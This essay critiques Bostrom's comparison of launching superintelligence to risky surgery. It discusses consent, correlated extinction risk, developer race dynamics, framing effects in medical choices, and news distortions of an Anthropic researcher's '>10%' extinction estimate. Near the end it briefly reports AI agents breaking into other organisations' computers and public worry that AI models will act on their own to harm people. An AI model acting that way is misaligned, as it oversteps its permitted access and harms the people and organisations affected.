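Bostrom's heart patient has months to live, but the average person alive has about 40 years, and so has more to lose from an early operation. Suppose the operation's risk is falling at a rate of 20% a year. By the formula in Bostrom's timing model, the heart patient should have the operation once the risk is below 86%, while the average person should wait until it is below 11%. A closer comparison to building superintelligence would be a healthy man of 33 who will probably die in his seventies, and whose doctor offers him a dangerous operation that might stop him ageing.

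The surgery comparison also depends on who the patient is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. But "everyone" means different things in the two claims. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that all people die together and nobody comes after them, while Bostrom means that each person now alive dies in turn as others are born.

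If the patient is humanity as a whole, old age isn't a fatal condition, because more people are born each day than die. The case for surgery would then depend on dangers to the whole species, such as nuclear war. Bostrom expects a well-aligned superintelligence to reduce those dangers, but his figures of 40 and 1,400 years are life expectancies for individuals. In the forum discussion of his paper, Oliver Habryka objected that the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without saying that the analogy depends on counting only people now alive.

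### Who agrees to the operation

A surgeon needs the patient's consent. A competent adult may refuse a bypass that would probably save his life, even for a reason his doctors think foolish. The surgeon then has no right to operate, even though the odds and benefits of surgery have not changed.

Jan Kulveit complained in the same discussion that Bostrom's analysis ignores the patient's own preferences and lets a utilitarian planner choose the date of the operation. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision still needs someone to work out the trade-offs, and that people can work out the trade-offs for AI without settling which person or institution should decide. He added that the processes that determine the outcome probably won't be the most legitimate ones, so it may be more useful to ask how each person should try to nudge the outcome.

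This is a fair defence of the calculation, but a weaker defence of the comparison with surgery. People accept very risky operations largely because the patient chose to have them. Someone who thinks of superintelligence as surgery may approve of launching it in the same way, even though hardly anyone agreed to it.

Häggström considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, a closer parallel than surgery because one project could affect almost everyone on Earth. He asks for a democratic vote on projects of that scale instead of consent from each individual. He also points out that even a successful superintelligence would probably upend the labour market and transform the rest of society, so consent would matter even if building it were perfectly safe.

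A supporter of an early launch could say that people are confused and would want a much longer life if they thought about it clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He isn't against all paternalism, but he rejects paternalism that offers people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

One of Bostrom's own sources shows how hard it is to choose for other people. In the study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, the people who would make decisions for the patients systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up remaining life for better health. Anyone deciding for eight billion strangers could make a similar mistake. Some commenters thought that most people care little about living for centuries, and that many religious or conservative people find the idea repellent. If so, a successful operation would be worth less to them than Bostrom's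 figures imply, so their preferences would affect the value of the operation as well as the right to perform it.

### One operation for everyone

If all 8.2 billion people had separate operations, each with a 10% risk of death, about 820 million would die, give or take a few tens of thousands, and about 7.4 billion would survive. If one operation treated everyone together at the same risk, there would be a 90% chance that nobody died and a 10% chance that everybody did. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, so life expectancy is also the same.

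The losses are still different. A patient who dies in surgery usually leaves behind children, friends, and colleagues who can finish his work. If everyone dies together, nobody is left to continue their work, and there will be no later generations. Extinction would avoid the grief that 820 million separate deaths would cause across most of the world, since no one would be left to mourn, but few people would consider that a good reason to prefer it.

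Treating everyone at once also makes a mistaken estimate far more dangerous. If surgeons believed the risk of death was 1% when it was really 50%, and they operated on patients separately, they would discover the mistake within the first few dozen and could stop. A single operation on everyone would have a 50% chance of killing them all before the surgeons could discover it.

Bostrom acknowledges that developers may release more capable systems gradually, with no single launch, but he thinks his reasoning should still apply. Gradual release would make AI more like a series of operations if people could see early signs of trouble and reverse course. But people might learn little about a stronger system from one too weak to escape human control, just as they would learn little about a surgeon's skill with hearts from his record with tonsils. Gradual release would also make it harder to say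 when anyone should ask for consent.

### The surgeon's record and interests

A surgeon who has performed 1,000 bypasses and lost 20 patients can tell the next patient that the risk of death is about 2%. If the patients are similar, the true risk is probably between 1% and 3%. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. This affects only how well the risk can be estimated, and how much that matters depends on the risk a person would accept. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, someone who would accept a risk of up to 97% would launch whether the risk was 3% or 50%, but someone who would accept at most 20% needs to know which it is.

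Surgeons sometimes perform an operation for the first time, usually on a few very ill patients with no other options. Building superintelligence would be like performing an untried operation on everyone, including billions of healthy people.

A surgeon who earns more by operating may also recommend too many operations. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he leaves this outside his analysis. Häggström thinks that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is driven more by glory and ambition than by money, and worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage him to go faster. The surgeon's motives are a reason to distrust his estimate of the risk and to let someone else decide, but they don't change what a successful operation is worth to the patient.

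Unlike a surgeon, an AI developer would die with the patients, which gives him a strong reason to be careful, but perhaps not strong enough. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A selfish developer would weigh the chance to live for centuries against the loss of a few decades, and give no weight to anyone who might live later. Binder adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. For example, a developer who would otherwise have held back might decide that the gamble is now good enough for him.

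Superintelligence also differs from surgery in that several developers may be able to build it, and the most confident one may launch first. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and each developer independently has an even chance of estimating it at 10% or 30%. Each will launch if its estimate is below 15%. With one developer, the chance of a launch is 50%. With five, it is 97%, because nobody launches only if all five estimate the risk at 30%. A patient who gets five opinions can follow the majority, but one developer can launch a system even if the other four think it is too risky.

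### Other treatments

Bostrom's patient will die without the operation. But humanity may be able to treat ageing without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research or AI systems that help scientists but can't act independently. These alternatives would make going without superintelligence less bad, though they wouldn't make superintelligence any more dangerous.

If other medicine raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the highest acceptable risk in a now-or-never launch would fall only from 97% to 93%, because both are far shorter than the 1,400 years expected after a successful launch. Timing would change more. If the risk started at 50% and fell at a rate of 20% a year, the best wait would lengthen from about 7.5 years to about 12, and the risk at launch would fall from 11% to below 5%.

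In one of Bostrom's examples, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Five years at today's death rate and 45 at a tenth of it would carry the same risk of dying as 9.5 years at today's rate.

He doubts that such help will come quickly, because new drugs need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. He also thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise the death rate than to lower it dramatically, since they could help people make biological weapons or provoke a war. Both points are reasonable, but slow trials would also delay some of the medicine that superintelligence invented, unless people trusted it enough to skip the trials.

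### Killing 97% so that 3% live 1,400 years

The surgery comparison is harder to defend in a case that one critic drew from a footnote in Bostrom's paper. Bostrom normally uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI kills everyone, but the footnote says that, more generally, it could be the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. The critic pointed out that, under this broader definition, the simple model implies that people should accept a deal that would certainly kill 97% of them so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years.

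| | Launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone | Lottery that kills 97% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 97% | 97% |
| Average remaining life | 42 years | 42 years |
| Expected deaths | 7.95 billion | 7.95 billion |
| Number of survivors | Everyone or no one | 246 million |
| Chance that humanity ends at once | 97% | Close to zero |

The average in both columns is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the 40 that people could otherwise expect. The averages match because they depend only on each person's chance of dying and the years that survivors gain, not on whether people die together, who picks the victims or who kills them. Caution about one's own lifespan doesn't distinguish the cases either, because each person faces the same gamble in both, assuming the lottery is fair. If people knew in advance who would survive, nobody's own expectation would be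 42 years, and the other 97% would have nothing to gain.

In his reply to the critic, Bostrom suggested two moral differences. The first is that going out and killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue. This difference concerns what anyone has the right to do. But the footnote also covers a case where developers launch an AI system in the ordinary way and it then kills 97% of people by itself. These developers don't set out to kill anyone, but if they expected this result, they would hardly be less to blame.

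His second reply is that a lottery equalises people's chances but leaves their outcomes radically unequal. Some people object to such inequality, especially when it has nothing to do with anyone's choices or efforts. This inequality does make the lottery worse than the launch, but it doesn't make the launch acceptable, because equal outcomes do little to make up for everyone dying.

The lottery's 246 million survivors could have children and rebuild, while the launch would probably end human history. The critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should therefore consider the launch worse than the lottery. Since the lottery is horrible, the critic concluded that the launch must be horrible too.

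That doesn't follow, because the lottery may be horrible mainly for reasons that don't apply to the launch. The lottery is certain to have victims, and it sacrifices them while others prosper. The critic suggested choosing survivors in groups, so that families and friends would live or die together, but this doesn't remove either objection. A slight concern for later generations might not outweigh these objections, but a strong one could, and then the critic's conclusion follows.

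The critic also applied the argument to Bostrom's more complicated models. In the case where people launch at a 32% risk, the matching lottery would kill about 2.6 billion people. The comparison is much less disturbing when the risk is tiny. A vaccine that killed one person in a million would kill about 8,200 if everyone took it, and most people would approve of it if it saved many millions of others. The 97% deal is therefore good evidence that a rise in average life expectancy can't justify a launch by itself, but not that people must reject every risk of death taken for the sake of longer lives.

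### A town that votes on one operation

The surgery comparison works better if the patient is a whole town, the last one on Earth. The residents all have a condition that will kill them in about 40 years on average, though children are still being born. A company has invented a treatment that might let people live for centuries or might kill them all. The treatment has never been tried on anyone, and the company can deliver it only through the water supply, so nobody can opt out. Researchers are making the treatment safer each year, and others are working on milder medicines.

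In this version, Bostrom's arithmetic is useful to every resident because it shows what they lose by waiting and what they could gain if the treatment works. But the company couldn't treat the water just because it had calculated that average life expectancy would rise. The residents would want doctors with no financial stake in the treatment to estimate the risk, and they would want to vote on whether to go ahead.

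A bare majority might not be enough. If 55% voted in favour, the other 45% would have to take the treatment against their will. Democracies impose risks on dissenting voters, for instance by building power stations, but those risks are far smaller than a one-in-ten chance of death. Häggström's demand for a solid majority of the world's population fits this case better than an individual patient's consent does. Even a unanimous vote would leave out young children and people not yet born.

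The residents could also vote on a date. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 20% a year, and each resident cares only about their own life expectancy. If only adults voted, and the middle voter had 35 years left to live, the town would wait about 7 years under the simplified timing rule. If parents also voted on behalf of their children, and the middle voter had 45 years left, the town would wait about 8 years. Concern for the town's survival could lengthen the wait far more than the children's votes would.

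## How wording and comparisons change the judgement of a risk

The town's vote could also depend on how the doctors described the treatment. A 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that everyone lives describe the same risk, but people sometimes judge them differently. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers in the 1970s began comparing survival rates with what patients wanted.

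### Long-run survival and the fear of dying soon

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery could offer them a better chance of surviving five years and a longer life expectancy than radiation therapy, but the operation itself might kill them. The patients were quite averse to any risk of immediate death. When the researchers combined this attitude with the survival data, radiation looked like the better choice for several of them.

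Researchers measure such attitudes with gambles. Suppose a patient values four certain years of life as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of ten years and a 30% chance of immediate death. If ten years are worth 1 to her and immediate death is worth 0, four years are worth 0.7. Suppose also that surgery would give her a 60% chance of ten years and otherwise kill her at once, while radiation would give her four years for certain. Surgery has the higher life expectancy (6 years against 4) and the higher five-year survival rate (60% against zero), but it is worth only 0.6 to her, while radiation is worth 0.7. Pauker and McNeil (1981) note that life expectancy and five-year survival, both standard measures, ignore patients' preferences.

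The answers may depend on the gamble, though. The 1978 interviews used a 50% chance of dying immediately. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, wondered whether patients would have seemed less cautious if the bad outcome had been death within a week. A patient who objects to suicide might refuse the gamble on principle, no matter how much she values extra years. Frightened patients may also forget how their choice affects their families. The same doubts apply to asking people what risk of immediate death they would accept to double their remaining lifespan. Depending on the answer, the acceptable risk from superintelligence can fall from 93% to 23%.

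Some people would also give up some chance of survival for a better life. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 managers, about treatments for cancer of the larynx. Patients lose their normal voice after surgery. Radiation usually preserves it, but only 30% to 40% of patients survive three years, fewer than after surgery. About 20% of the volunteers would have chosen radiation. If surgery gave a 60% chance of survival and radiation 35%, a person who maximised the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the life would choose radiation only if life without a normal voice was worth less than 58% (35/60) of life with one.

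### The same figures as survivors or as deaths

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and three other researchers then tested whether wording alone could change a choice. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each point, and others read how many would have died.

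| Time | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

*Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) describes a study by McNeil's team in which 75% of participants chose surgery when they read about survivors, but only 58% did when they read about deaths. The wording affected physicians as well as patients and students. Surgery was also more attractive when people read about life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at each point, or when they knew which treatment was which. McNeil's team thought the difference between 0 and 10 deaths looked larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors.

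The five-year figures favour surgery, but they don't show when people die. If deaths occur at an even pace within each period, 100 surgery patients live about 283 years in total over the first five years, and 100 radiation patients live about 287. Surgery's advantage comes entirely after those five years, because 34 of its patients are still alive then, compared with 22 of the radiation patients. Radiation is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly wants to see a grandchild born next year.

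Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a much larger effect. Of those who read about survivors, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% of those who read about deaths. Students of medicine and statistics were affected too. But some participants complained that the numbers were wrong. They had added 10, 32 and 66 deaths and got 108 deaths among 100 patients, but the 66 already included the earlier deaths.

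The two researchers therefore rewrote the question for another 180 students. Half saw the original wording, and the rest read that 10 patients would die during surgery, 22 more by the end of the first year and another 34 by the end of the fifth.

| Wording | Chose surgery after reading about survivors | Chose surgery after reading about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original running totals | 64% | 22% |
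| Deaths listed period by period | 73% | 71% |

In a third study, 430 people read only about deaths. When the deaths were given as running totals, 17% chose surgery and about half thought the numbers were wrong. When they were given separately for each period, between 59% and 69% chose surgery and about 11% thought the numbers were wrong.

This is good evidence that misread totals caused much of the effect, at least in Italy. They may not explain all of it, because a small study that listed deaths period by period still found an effect of wording, though another study did not. The effect in 1982 was much smaller than the one in Milan, so its size depends on who answers and how.

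Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge AI differently when told that there is a 10% chance of extinction rather than a 90% chance of avoiding it. The closest evidence is that the wording of Katja Grace's survey questions changed AI researchers' estimates. Forecasts about AI also use running totals, which can be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for rapid progress are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The total is 10%, but a reader who added the figures would get 16%. Writing them as 1% by 2030, 4 more percentage points by 2050 and 5 more by 2100 would be clearer.

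The wording can also make a small change in risk look large or small. Raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% sounds like a minor improvement, but the same change cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, which removes a tenth of the danger. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points gives a 0.1% chance of saving everyone and a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether anyone dies. Gowers's figure for this cut is eight million expected lives, which someone might misread as eight million particular people being saved.

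### What one number hides about a prognosis

In 1982 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer with a median survival of eight months. This median means that half of patients live longer than eight months, and The Health Care Blog's *hope statistics and the overtreatment of cancer* (2016) explains that some live much longer. In *The Median Isn't the Message*, Gould (1985) suspected that most people would take the figure to mean they would probably be dead in eight months.

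Suppose nine patients live for 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 24, 60 and 240 months. The median is 8 months and the mean is about 40, but neither figure shows that one patient lived for 20 years. According to OncLive's *is the median all we should offer our patients*, Gould had no reason to rule out being among the patients who live longest. He also had reasons to expect to live longer than the median, since he was fairly young and his doctors had found the disease early. He died of a different cancer in 2002, 20 years after the diagnosis.

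A single p(doom) similarly leaves out the timing of the danger. Two forecasters may both give a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. One expects a risk of about 1% every year, while the other thinks somebody will build superintelligence in the ninth year and that this event carries nearly all the risk. They would disagree about whether a pause next year would help much. The number also leaves out how good life would be in the other 90% of cases, just as a survival rate leaves out whether the survivors can speak.

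The comparison with Gould is limited. His doctors had observed the long tail in records of many patients, but nobody has such records for superintelligence.

### Metaphors and words for probability

People who discuss AI also use comparisons, such as surgery or Russian roulette, and these might affect judgement even when the numbers stay the same. In the best-known experiments on metaphor, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked students to read about rising crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting it. About three-quarters of the first group proposed more policing or punishment, compared with just over half of the second.

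Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the study in 2014 with several improvements, including a version of the text without a metaphor. In four experiments they found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. Reading about crime made people favour tougher enforcement whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor did have an effect. Metaphors therefore don't reliably change policy preferences, and any effect may depend on details of the text.

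No experiment seems to have compared surgery with Russian roulette as descriptions of superintelligence. The crime studies are a weak guide because each metaphor was only a word or two in a story about an unfamiliar place, while the comparisons in the AI debate are whole arguments that people can reject. Someone may favour a launch after hearing the surgery comparison because the metaphor influenced her, or because it reminded her that people also die during a delay.

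The evidence about words for probability is stronger. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the warning, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the phrase.

People can misread probability words even when the words have been defined. The United Nations' climate panel uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90% and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10%. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They interpreted the phrases more accurately when the numbers appeared next to the words.

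### How the news restated "more than 10%"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill everyone and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought the models of the time posed little risk, but wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

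In his post, Hubinger named an event and a deadline, and made clear that the estimate was his own. News organisations kept much of this but often changed a detail. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, printed the post in full. But the headline left out "more than", and the first sentence added that the danger applied "without proper safeguards", which made his overall estimate conditional.

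Some coverage also changed the deadline. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its first sentence but "within the decade" under the headline, which a reader could take to mean by 2030. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributes both to Coxon, though the article attributes the number correctly. Even Shendruk, who wrote to warn people against trusting the figure, quoted it accurately but then described it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

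If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years means only a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by then would require a yearly risk more than twice as high.

Some outlets also blurred the difference between what AI could do and what it will do. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no deadline and combines "10% chance" with "could". The BBC used the same combination in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Read literally, that wording gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the chance that it does. Hubinger used "could" in one sentence and gave his probability in the next.

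Scribner replaced the number with a "non-zero chance" that researchers had "acknowledged". A one-in-a-billion chance is also non-zero, and "acknowledged" made a personal estimate sound like a finding, because people acknowledge facts. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept the figure and the deadline, but Fox Business gave the web page a title in which a senior official "admits" the risk. Each change is small, but together they let a reader believe that the company has measured a one-in-ten chance of extinction within about four years.

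Shendruk also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as fraud with faked videos. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harm, and participants remained much more concerned about immediate harm throughout. This is evidence against the simplest version of Shendruk's claim, but we can't tell from a few headlines in an experiment how months of coverage would affect a government's priorities.

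### Planes, pandemics and diseases

Commentators have compared the estimated risk from AI with familiar dangers. In *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) applied the title question to Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. Shendruk, by contrast, wrote that the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on more than a century of aviation data, while a forecast of extinction has no similar basis.

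Both comparisons can be right, because one is about how bad a 10% risk would be and the other is about whether 10% is the correct figure. The question about boarding a plane also makes refusal look easy, because a passenger who stays at home loses only a trip. People who prefer the surgery comparison think that refusing superintelligence would lead to many deaths.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) compared Hubinger with epidemiologists during the Covid-19 pandemic, who could study infected populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold argued that when the head of a research team says "10%", the public assumes the number is based on expertise and evidence. He wanted researchers to explain the dangers without giving a number.

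He is right that the public may mistake a judgement for a measurement, but a warning without a number is still a judgement. If Hubinger had warned of a "serious possibility", some readers would probably have taken it to mean 20% and others 80%, and nobody could have compared his view with anyone else's. It would be better to keep the figure and say where it comes from.

Putting estimates of different quality on one chart makes the difference harder to see. A chart on an internet forum compared AI with diseases and other ordinary causes of death for a young adult in Britain. It gave AI a 3.7% chance of killing the person over about 30 years and everything else a total of about 5.3%, which made AI the most likely single cause of an early death. A reader objected that the medical figures came from counts of recent deaths, while the AI figure was a prediction of something that had never happened.

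The chart's author replied that the medical figures were forecasts too, because they assumed that death rates would stay as they were, with no new medicines, no worse pandemic and no major war. This is fair, but errors in those assumptions are likely to be much smaller than errors in the AI estimate. Another reader supposed that the AI estimate could be ten times too high or too low. AI's share of the risk of an early death could then range from about 6% to 87%, instead of the 41% the chart implied.

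The chart should show how widely the estimates for AI range, so that nobody thinks its bar is based on death certificates. The wide range isn't a reason to put AI lower on the chart, because high estimates contribute most to an average.

Readers also reacted differently to the same figures. The author told worried readers that 3.7% "just isn't that high". Another person was frightened to learn of a roughly 5% chance of dying within 30 years from causes other than AI.

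### What the autumn's polls asked

Polls that autumn found widespread support for slower AI development, but the level of support depended partly on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the exact wording of the questions. The table lists the four polls taken after Hubinger's post.

| Poll | Question | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
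| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 2,051 adults |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should they stop or slow down developing powerful AI until their safety can be evaluated? | 30% stop, 47% slow down | 1,202 adults |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too fast? | 64% too fast | 2,140 adults |
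| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 1,381 registered voters |

The first two polls took place about a week apart, yet support for stopping was two and a half times as high in the second. Quinnipiac asked about halting development only of powerful systems, and only until somebody had evaluated safety, while CBS News asked about stopping without those limits. A person can want a safety check without wanting development to end, so the results needn't conflict. Other differences, such as how the pollsters found respondents, may also have contributed to the gap.

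The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) says that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. That accurately describes the answers to the CBS poll's question, but the Quinnipiac poll alone would have led to a different headline. The CBS poll also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

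None of the questions in the table covered how likely people thought extinction was. We can't infer it from a wish to slow down, since people could answer "too fast" simply because they fear for their jobs.

The polls can't show whether Hubinger changed anyone's mind, either. In the fifth poll that Hendrix collected, from January, Fox News found that 59% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. The October figure was 12 points higher, but the question was different. Between the two polls, AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers, and the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace.

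### What a clear statement of the risk should contain

A clear estimate gives the event, the deadline, any conditions, the range of uncertainty and the basis. Imagine that a researcher wrote:

"My best estimate is a 15% chance that AI kills every human being by September 2036. This is the average of my estimates of 25% if development continues at full speed and 5% if there is an international slowdown, which I think are equally likely. A year of new evidence could easily move my overall estimate to 5% or 40%. The figure is a judgement based on safety tests and on arguments about more powerful systems, because there are no past cases to count."

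The event is a death toll, so readers don't have to guess what "doom" includes or whether "could" refers to an ability. The deadline is a calendar date, so it can't change from ten years to four when a journalist shortens the statement. The two conditional figures show how much the researcher thinks a slowdown would help, which matters more for policy than the 15%.

In the forum discussion of the chart, its author wondered what it could mean to say that a probability lies between 0.5% and 50%, since a probability already expresses uncertainty. One good answer is that the range shows how far the person's estimate might move if they learned more or thought for longer, and so how much further research might be worth. Hubinger's ">10%" gave only a lower limit, so it fits a belief of 11% as well as one of 60%.

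People can state the basis for an estimate briefly. Scribner reports that when Hinton gave his own estimate of 10% to 20%, he told CNN that anyone who puts a number on the risk is "really just making a wild guess".
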